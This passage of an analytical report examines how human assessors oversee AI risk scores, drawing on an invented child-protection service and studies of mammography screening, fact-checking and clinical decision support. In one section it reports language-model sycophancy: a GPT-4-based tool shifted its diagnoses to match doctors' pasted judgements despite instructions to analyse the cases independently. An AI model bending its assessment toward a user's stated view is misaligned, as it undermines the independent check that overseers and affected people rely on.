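| Middle | 146 | 447 | +0.067 | Defer to an assessor |

A λ of 0.5 makes finding one harm worth 11.5 false alarms, because harmless reports outnumber harmful ones 11.5 to 1. Managers should convert λ into such a ratio before approving it, since 0.5 can be mistaken for a neutral setting.

The example uses two wide bands, while CoDoC estimates a smooth curve across all scores. Smoothing matters when past cases include few positives because it gives a definite boundary. Without it, many thresholds may perform equally well on those cases, with no way to tell which will work best on new ones.

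Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally interpret each mammogram, and a third sometimes arbitrates. This process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. At one setting, CoDoC deferred some cases to the same process, and the combination achieved a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9% while cutting the clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives, though these specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

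Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. Across the test set, that would mean about 14 more cancers found and about 250 more false alarms. The paper describes the lower specificity as non-inferior because it allowed a margin of five percentage points. A screening service might accept about 18 false alarms per extra cancer found, but it should make that decision itself.

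CoDoC also reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the other two, no deferral policy based on the score could have produced a significant improvement, since a deferral rule helps only if the score indicates when the clinician would do better.

All these results come from past records. The clinicians had made their decisions without knowing that an algorithm would select some cases for them, so the study couldn't show whether selection would change how they worked. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when it announced the research.

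### A review rule with costs

The invented service can use a simpler rule that makes its assumptions visible. For a report that the tool leaves unflagged, let:

- p be the chance that the tool missed a harm;
- r be the catch rate, the chance that the assessor corrects such a miss;
- L be the loss from a missed harm;
- c be the cost of a review;
- w be the chance that the assessor wrongly overturns a correct result;
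- F be the cost of doing so, which here means a needless visit.

Assuming that a visit always prevents the harm, a review is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × w × F

Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = (c + w × F) / (r × L + w × F)

With a perfect assessor (r = 100%, w = 0), this becomes c / L, the 0.2% lower limit from Chow's rule. The assessors in the invented audit corrected 27% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrode 3.4% of its correct results. The table applies the rule to the low band, where p is 0.5%.

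| Assessors (invented service) | r | w | Break-even p | Net result of reviewing the low band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the audit | 27% | 3.4% | 0.99% | Loss of about €332,000 |
| Keep every right first judgement, still accept good advice | 68% | 3.4% | 0.39% | Gain of about €181,000 |
| Decide without seeing the score | 68% | 13.6% | 0.69% | Loss of about €327,000 |

Reviewing all 5,000 reports costs €500,000 in staff time. If assessors perform as they did in the audit, they would find about seven of the 25 missed harms and cause about 169 needless visits. At the same rate of wrong overrides, they would need to catch at least 54% of the missed harms for the low band to be worth reviewing.

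Hiding the score would raise the catch rate to 68%, but assessors would lose the benefit of correct scores and order about 677 unnecessary visits. Review is worthwhile only if assessors can reject wrong scores while still using correct ones.

If the service would run out of staff time before money, it should rank reports by the expected benefit of review per hour and work down the list. A report with a slightly lower p might then come first if an assessor can check it in five minutes.

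#### The price of a missed harm

Many people would object to pricing a serious injury at €50,000, or at any sum. Compensation awards, treatment costs and surveys of what people would pay to avoid a risk can give very different figures, and none fully represents what an abused child loses. A service with limited staff still has to weigh the cost of reviews against the harm they prevent, whether or not it puts a price on that harm. At a catch rate of 68%, reviewing the low band costs about €39,000 for each harm prevented, and at 27% it costs about €99,000. Elected officials can debate those figures without first agreeing on a value for L.

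These prices also make a missed harm 50 times as bad as a needless visit, whereas earlier examples made it nine times as bad. If L were €9,000, the break-even point would rise to 5.4% at a catch rate of 27% and to 2.2% at a catch rate of 68%, and reviewing the low band would not be worthwhile at either rate. A service that uses one ratio to set its flags and another to choose cases for review should be able to explain why they differ.

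#### The limits of a single catch rate

Using one catch rate for all errors is a simplification. If the assessors in the audit had caught only 8% of missed harms, the break-even point would be about 3.3%. The misses in the low band may also be the hardest to catch, since a family with almost no warning signs in the tool's data may have few in its case file.

If the same two rates apply to flagged reports, letting an assessor cancel a recommended visit would save an average of €169 per report by catching false alarms, but lose €635 by cancelling visits that were needed. The review would cost another €100. It would be rash to send staff to every flagged household without allowing cancellations on the basis of these figures, because assessors might cancel correct flags much less often than 3.4% of the time. The service has to measure r and w separately for flagged and unflagged reports, and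 preferably for each score band.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a proof that a rule for combining people and AI generally can't outperform both if it uses only their overall accuracies. It has to use information about which cases each handles better.

### Single or double reading in the MASAI trial

The best real-world test of using a risk score to set the level of human review is MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. In the intervention group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or above. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

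The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, across all the women, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the screen-reading workload by 44%. Removing the second reader altogether would have reduced the workload by about half.

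These figures could not show whether the lighter review missed dangerous cancers, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

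| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial allowed an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening was acceptably safe by this standard. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, despite Lund University's headline about fewer missed cases. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, but it also rises when screening detects more cancers without preventing any interval cancers.

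At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports redistributing second opinions but doesn't directly support closing the invented service's low-band reports without anyone reading them. The closest equivalent would be to have one assessor read every unflagged report and a second read those with the highest scores. The trial also introduced the routing rule and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

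The trial's design would be harder for a protection service to copy than its rule, because most breast cancers that screening misses eventually cause symptoms that bring the patient to a doctor, whereas abuse can remain hidden for years.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Routing can also let software decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested this with online fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look up the answers and earned money for accuracy. The language model GPT-4o, which had no internet access in the experiment, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

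In the first stage, 1,501 people each saw the AI's estimates for 30 statements. Agarwal and colleagues used the participants' answers to calculate V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing an estimate of x. Automation is more accurate than human review when V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. Automation was more accurate for estimates below 33% and above 69%. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI.

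They then tested five arrangements on new participants and compared the results with the AI's accuracy alone:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimates | 72.3% |
| People, with estimates simplified to three values | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise, without the estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise, with the estimates | 74.9% |

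Dividing the cases between people and AI worked better than giving them all to either one. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar had likewise concluded from an earlier radiology experiment that the best design rarely gives cases to people assisted by AI, unless someone can correct their mistakes in using it.

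The fact-checkers gave too much weight to their own information. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimates would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem, so a service can't assume its assessors will make the same mistakes as either group.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers another reason to withhold the AI's result from some reviewers. In its model, people treat the result as new evidence even when it rests partly on facts they already know, so they count those facts twice. They decide better without the result if the AI is weak and its information overlaps moderately with theirs.

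As AI tools improve, requiring a person to decide every case can make results less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of the statements. They assumed that people would respond to its estimates as they had in 2024. With internet access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of cases, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the model's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

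That conclusion depends on counting all errors equally. A 31% estimated chance that a statement was true was low enough for the AI to label it false without human review, but no protection service would close a report with a 31% chance of serious harm. The method allows other objectives, so a service could recalculate the boundaries using its own weights for each type of error. It would also need to test its own staff, who may know much more about a family than the tool does.

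### How review rules fail

A review rule can't help with errors in cases it exempts from close review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in data from Norway's breast screening programme, 45.0% of interval cancers received the top score from the version of an AI system used in MASAI and 44.5% from a newer version. A rule that reserves double reading for the top score would therefore give more than half of these cancers a single reader. In the invented service, lowering the cut-off for review far enough to include the 25 harms in the low band would also send thousands of harmless reports to review.

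The rule can be wrong for a subgroup if the tool is poorly calibrated for it, even when the average is right. Suppose 500 of the reports in the low band concern families with no earlier records, and that these reports include ten of the 25 missed harms. The risk is then 2% in those reports and 0.33% in the other 4,500, for an average of 0.5%. At a catch rate of 27%, the break-even point is 0.99%, so the service would leave the whole band unreviewed, although the 500 reports are worth reviewing. At a catch rate of 68%, the break-even point is 0.39%, so the service would review the whole band, although the other 4,500 reports fall below that point. The service should therefore calculate p separately for groups about which the tool has little data.

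Drift in the data can move cases across a review threshold even when no one changes the rule. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when NHS screening services ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. A supplier's update can have a similar effect. In the Norwegian study, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. An agency that installs an update should recalculate its review thresholds before relying on them.

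Assessors who know that the "light review" pile contains reports the tool rated as safe may also look for reasons to close them. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance. Their own information also became somewhat less accurate when the AI gave a high probability that a statement was false. A catch rate measured on ordinary files may therefore be too high for files labelled low risk. If the rate fell from 68% to below 54%, reviewing the low band would be a waste of money. Methods that treat the expert as a fixed predictor do not account for this effect.

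Finally, a rule that removes ordinary cases changes what assessors learn. If the invented service closed the low band automatically, 15.5% of the remaining reports would end in serious harm, compared with 8% of all reports. Assessors might come to see danger as normal, and new staff would have less chance to learn what a safe family looks like. Neither MASAI nor the fact-checking experiment tested this, because the radiologists still saw ordinary mammograms and the fact-checkers worked for only one session.

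The service would also stop learning about the cases it no longer reviewed. Randomly selecting some of them for full review would help, but serious harm is so rare in the low band that a small sample could not reliably show whether the rate had changed. A sample of 500 would contain 2.5 missed harms on average, or five if the rate had doubled. But even if the rate had not changed, a sample that size would have about an 11% chance of containing five or more. Assessors who catch only 27% of harms would also overlook most of those in the sample. The service would need a larger sample, more careful reviewers and later checks on what happened to the families.

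## Presenting the score so that assessors check it

In the hypothetical protection service, assessors working alone reached the right answer in 68% of the cases that the tool got wrong. After seeing the score, they abandoned most of those answers and corrected only 27% of the tool's errors. A developer can try to close that gap by changing when the score appears, what appears beside it and how much work it takes to disagree. Researchers have tested most of these changes, usually on medical cases or online puzzles. Several of them helped people resist wrong advice but also made them less willing to use correct advice.

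### Judging before or after seeing the score

People tend to interpret new information in light of the first number or opinion they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. An assessor who opens a file marked "low risk" may read an ambiguous injury as an accident. If assessors write down their own decision, such as "visit", before they see the score, they have a judgement to compare with it.

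Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's results together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the results and could revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results with the image reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

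Judging first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. These figures cover the findings on which radiologists are least likely to disagree:

| | Saw the AI's results at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, differences this small could be due to chance. If they carried over to the invented service, whose tool is right 88.2% of the time, judging first would lower average accuracy by 0.882 × 2 − 0.118 × 4 = 1.3 percentage points. Judging first would raise average accuracy only if the tool were wrong in more than a third of cases. A service might still accept the loss if most of the errors this avoided were missed harms.

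The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they disagreed with it. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion than radiologists who saw the AI's answers first. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in the time spent per image, but the radiologists' speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest one. Judging first made almost no difference for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those closely anyway.

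With a strong AI system, showing its answer first may work better than having assessors judge first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 before or after working through written cases. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Both groups beat the 75% scored by doctors using ordinary reference sources. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial didn't test which order makes doctors better at catching them.

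Other evidence suggests that experts do defer more when the advice comes first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this effect occurred among physicians and was particularly strong when they saw the AI's explanation before forming their own view.

In the invented service's audit, assessors already gave a first judgement, and they still followed the tool in 69% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Recording a judgement gives assessors a position to defend, but they may defer to the tool anyway.

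### Deliberate friction

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors and pilots use checklists for this purpose, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. In software, the step might be a delay, a button that reveals the advice on request, or a requirement that users make their own judgement first.

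Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three on an online task about food. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to ask for them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first. The analysis covered 199 people.

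| Choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| With cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant. Forcing also made no difference to average accuracy across all questions. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. The published averages imply that correct choices of ingredient fell from about 72% to 67% in those questions. None of the three forms of forcing did significantly better than the others.

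Participants found the interfaces with forcing functions more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can add to mental load and make people perform worse. An assessor who faces the same delay 40 times a day may also start using it for other tasks, such as email, instead of reviewing the case.

A later medical trial found no benefit from making people judge first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 participants classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90%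 to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Those who had to judge before seeing the advice caught 52%, and those who saw the advice first caught 65%. These results don't support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that requiring people to judge first would help. They also don't establish that the requirement is harmful, since the two groups performed about equally well over the whole experiment.

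The participants who judged first gave up right answers after seeing the AI's advice, as the assessors in the invented audit did. Their accuracy in classifying the recordings before they saw the advice did not fall significantly, but they became less confident in those first judgements. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

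The last block was artificial, because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and few real tools go from 90% to 0% accuracy in 40 cases. Still, participants were already less accurate with the AI than without it when the AI was right 50% or 60% of the time.

The two experiments may differ because answers were easier to verify in one than in the other. Someone who pauses over a picture of a meal can see the rice that the AI overlooked, but a pause may not make anyone more certain about a faint heart murmur. If this explanation is right, forcing will help most when the file contains clear evidence against the score, such as a recent hospital letter, and least when the assessor has only a vague sense that something is wrong.

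### Nudges that point to doubtful cases

A nudge tries to influence a decision without restricting it. An interface can direct assessors' attention to the cases where the advice is most likely to be wrong, instead of slowing every decision equally.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June, reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in using AI. They worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning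 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for any of the warnings and delays, because the physicians faced realistic errors and could decide whether to consult the AI at all. But the score measured the quality of their reasoning, not the share of errors they caught. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. And the physicians may have deferred to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. That would improve their answers if the three rating models were good at spotting errors, but it wouldn't make the physicians better at overseeing AI.

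A warning can also make people less careful about cases without one. Suppose a second model in the invented service marks 1,000 of the 8,500 unflagged reports as doubtful, and these include 120 of the 240 missed harms. If assessors currently catch 27% of missed harms, they find about 65. With the warning, they might catch 50% of the harms in the marked reports. If their catch rate in the other reports then fell to 5%, they would find 60 + 6 = 66 in total, only about one more than without the second model. The service should measure catch rates in both groups.

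### Explanations

A fluent explanation can make a wrong score more convincing, even though knowing why the tool gave a score should help a person tell when the reason is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed came from this research.

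*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that results vary because people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, for example by showing a path that ran through a wall. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to read it.

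The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that, in medicine, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias.

In the invented service, about one in 35 unflagged reports contains a missed harm. At ten minutes per report, an assessor who never overlooked anything would need almost six hours to find each one. If an explanation reduced the check to two minutes without hiding any evidence, the same assessor would need about 70 minutes. People are much more likely to keep doing a two-minute check.

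Links to the underlying records would help assessors catch errors in the score's inputs. If the tool counted six police calls, the assessor could open them and discover that two concerned a previous tenant. The links would also remind the assessor that the score already reflects those calls. A list of the factors that raised or lowered the score would not help much, because the assessor can't tell from "police contact: high" whether the underlying record is right.

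Such an explanation covers only the information the tool used. If a child has just described being hit and the tool does not read the allegation, the score may be badly wrong even if every reason on the screen is accurate. The screen should therefore state which parts of the file the tool did not use. Workers in the Colorado trial knew what information their tool left out, and this may have helped them use its scores without following them closely.

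### Confidence displays

With a well-calibrated probability, an assessor can see which results deserve more attention. In the invented service, the label "not flagged" covers both the low band, where 0.5% of reports would end in serious harm, and the middle band, where 6.1% would. An assessor who sees only the label has no reason to spend longer on a report from the middle band, although it is about 12 times as likely to end in serious harm.

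Adding a label to the probability can undo some of this benefit. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, with a red triangle if it reached 60%. Among those who saw the AI's results at once, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% when the AI's confidence was between 55% and 59% to 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. A few points of confidence can hardly justify such a jump, so the radiologists were probably reacting to the triangle. Among those who made their own judgment first, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. A protection service needs a threshold to organise its work, but it does not have to mark every score above the threshold in red.

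A confidence figure also helps little unless people can act on it. In the experiment on meals, participants who saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain did not perform significantly better than those who saw only its suggestion and explanation. A person who reads "60% confident" still needs a way to find out whether the AI is wrong in this case.

Miscalibrated figures lead assessors to focus on the wrong files. In the invented service, families without records have a risk of 2%, so a screen showing the low band's average of 0.5% would understate their risk by a factor of four.

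An accuracy figure can also go out of date. In the heart-sound experiment, an extreme case, participants had only the 96% from validation to go on while the system failed. A service that displays an accuracy figure should calculate it from its own recent cases, show the date and remove it after a software update until someone has measured it again. Trust is also difficult to restore after a visible failure. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarises earlier research in which trust fell quickly after errors and did not fully recover when performance stabilised.

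When an assessor disagrees with the tool, the most useful figure to show may be how often the tool was right in similar disagreements. In the invented audit, the tool was right in 17% of disagreements about families without records and 79% of the rest, so showing these two figures could help assessors decide whether to keep their own judgement or the tool's. The service would first have to confirm this difference on new cases, because a pattern found by searching through 200 disagreements may not last.

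### Tools built on language models

A conventional risk model calculates its score from fixed inputs, regardless of what the assessor thinks. A language model can read the allegation itself, which would fill an important gap, but it may also read the assessor's opinion and change its answer to match. Researchers call this sycophancy and attribute it partly to training that rewards answers people like.

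Everett and colleagues found signs in their transcripts that the doctors' answers influenced the model's. Some doctors judged the case before using the system, then pasted in their answers along with the case. The instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where the model had answered first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group only 3% of the time. The researchers had not planned this comparison and the sample is small, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

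This creates a problem for services that want assessors to judge first, because the recorded judgement can influence the model's assessment, which is supposed to check it. An assessor who wrongly writes "no concern" and then reads the same conclusion from the model will probably feel more certain. Telling the model to ignore the judgement did not work. It is safer to generate and store the model's assessment before the assessor types anything, and to prevent later conversation from changing it. The assessor can still question the model afterwards.

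Everett and colleagues noticed that the model could give different answers to different doctors about the same case. A developer can use this variation to show uncertainty by running each file several times and displaying the range of scores. If one run gives 4% and another gives 19%, an assessor should know that before reading any confident explanation of the score. Agreement between runs is less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Comparing models from different families, as Qazi and colleagues did, may expose more errors, though such models can also make the same mistakes.

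Sometimes the tool should give no score. Suppose the invented service's tool gave no score for the 500 reports in the low band about families without records, and assessors decided these unaided. At the audit's rates, they would find about seven of the ten missed harms instead of three, but order about 67 needless visits instead of 17. That is roughly 12 more needless visits for each additional harm found, which is slightly too many if the service counts a missed harm as nine false alarms, but easily worthwhile if it uses the 50 to 1 ratio from its review costs. The audit's disagreements also suggested that assessors may do better than average with these families, which would strengthen the case for withholding the score.

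All of this needs testing with the exact model and instructions the service will use. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model may be more or less easily swayed. Software should also enforce the steps that matter, because the customised GPT-4 left out its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of the cases where the doctor judged first.

### Effort and attitude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took a little extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors.

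Requiring written reasons only for overrides may discourage corrections, because overriding the score then takes more effort than accepting it. A service could reduce that effort by letting assessors choose from a short list of common reasons. Changing assessors' attitudes to AI is harder, and selecting only sceptics would risk more underreliance.

People also put in less effort when the work seems pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive, with one calling it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

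In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing examples with other tutors and a revision of the assistant based on the tutors' comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues concluded that an interface can't make up for people being unable to see how their interventions affect the result. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors found, so it is evidence only about motivation.

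The filter would need changing for risk assessment. Tutors could skip dull conversations, but assessors who skipped dull reports would leave unread the files in which a missed harm attracts no attention. Assessors could instead choose the order in which they read their allocated reports. The page for sharing examples would transfer more easily, because the tutors had been applying different standards and wanted to agree on one. Managers would still have to set the standard.

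### What the invented service should try first

Reading all 10,000 reports at ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours a year. These are rough estimates of what each change would add:

| Change (invented service) | Assumption | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Show how often similar cases end in harm, and what the tool did not use | 10 seconds per report | 28 |
| Link the score to the records behind it | 1 minute per flagged report | 25 |
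| Record a judgement before showing the score | 30 seconds per report | 83 |
| Ask for a reason when an assessor drops a first judgement to follow the tool | 2 minutes in 1,380 cases | 46 |
| Add warnings from a second model | 6 minutes for each of 1,000 reports | 100 |

The service should start with the better figures and the links to records. Both make the score easier to check without adding a step for assessors, and they take little work, although the developer has to keep the figures up to date. The links might even save time if assessors already search for those records by hand.

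It should then try recording first judgements in the middle band only, which would take about 29 hours a year and cover 215 of the 240 missed harms. There is little reason to choose a fixed waiting period instead, because it would take just as long and leave the auditor with nothing to analyse. Warnings from a second model can wait until someone has checked how often that model is right about the service's cases.

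Requiring assessors to give a reason when they drop a first judgement is the most direct response to the audit, but none of these experiments tested it. In a year, assessors would switch from a wrong answer to a right one about 900 times and from a right answer to a wrong one about 480 times. If the requirement prevented 15% of both, the service would avoid 72 errors and create 135. It would reduce total errors only if it prevented harmful switches at almost twice the rate of helpful ones. The service should therefore try it with a few assessors before imposing it on everyone.

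## Giving assessors feedback on their judgements

A better screen makes a score easier to check, but assessors still do not find out whether their decisions were right. In the hypothetical protection service, they abandon 60% of their correct first judgements when the tool is wrong, and nothing in their ordinary work would show them this. A learning loop could, but its content matters a great deal, because people who see a long series of outcomes can still end up believing a tool that was wrong throughout.

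### How the loop works

A learning loop for assessors has six steps:

1. The assessor reads the file and enters a first judgement, with a percentage for confidence.
2. The software shows the score.
3. The assessor makes the final decision and gives a short reason.
4. The service finds out what happened, or an experienced colleague judges the file without seeing the score or the decision.
5. The assessor gets all of this back together, while they still remember the case.
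6. The assessor applies the lesson to new cases, and the service checks whether the errors change.

Suppose an assessor in the invented service reads a neighbour's report about a bruised child and enters "visit, 70% sure". The assessor then sees a score of 3% and closes the report, giving the reason "no history". Two weeks later, a reviewer who has seen neither the score nor the decision concludes that someone should have visited. The assessor had noticed the danger but dropped a sound judgement because of the low score.

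An assessor's stated confidence and reason help to explain such mistakes. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who accepts wrong advice may trust the AI too much or themselves too little. Persuasive explanations can make people trust the AI too much, while a run of recent failures can make them lose confidence in their own judgement.

Assessors often learn more from a colleague's review of a decision than from its outcome. Most families with a 3% risk come to no harm, so closing a case carelessly usually turns out fine, and harm occasionally follows even a careful decision to close. A reviewer can judge whether the decision made sense given what was in the file. The service should still compare reviewers' judgements with outcomes where these are known.

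### Why ordinary work teaches so little

Each of the invented service's 20 assessors handles 500 reports a year, on which the tool makes about 59 errors, 47 of them false alarms and 12 missed harms. Assessors could learn from that many errors if they found out about them, but they usually don't. When a visit to a flagged household finds nothing, the assessor can't tell whether the flag was wrong, the family hid the problem or the visit itself prevented the harm. An assessor who closes a report gets no news of what happens next, and if the child is hurt eight months later, the new report may go to someone else.

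Suppose an assessor visits every flagged household and prevents half of the harm that would otherwise occur. Among unflagged reports, the assessor flags 27% of those that would lead to harm and 3.4% of the harmless ones, the same rates as in the earlier audit. Within the year, the assessor learns of a third of the harms that follow a closure.

| One assessor's year (invented service) | Reports | Dangerous cases | Harm the assessor learns of |
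|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and visited | 75 | 28 (37%) | 14 (19%) |
| Not flagged and closed | 408 | 9 (2.2%) | 3 (0.7%) |

To this assessor, flags look half as accurate as they are, and unflagged reports look three times as safe. Both mistaken impressions encourage fewer visits, and even a conscientious assessor could grow steadily more certain of them over ten years of work.

### Physicians who saw the evidence and missed it

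Even immediate feedback on the outcome of every case may not correct a false belief. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians chose whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

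| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's correct effectiveness rating, out of 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
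| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the patients with the favourable label. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug had a substantial effect. The researchers asked the physicians for their opinions of AI only in the first experiment, and those opinions made no measurable difference to how they prescribed.

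The physicians' own choices made the evidence hard to interpret. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 of them recover. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, which is the same rate, but 16 recoveries after treatment are more memorable than five without it. Similarly, assessors who visit nearly all flagged families rarely see what happens to a flagged family that nobody visits.

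The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease or the patient. The experiments also had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert, so they don't show that AI was the cause. But the physicians never saw the recovery rates side by side. A service can show assessors that comparison, and they would probably learn more from it than from another 60 individual outcomes.

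### Training people to notice wrong advice

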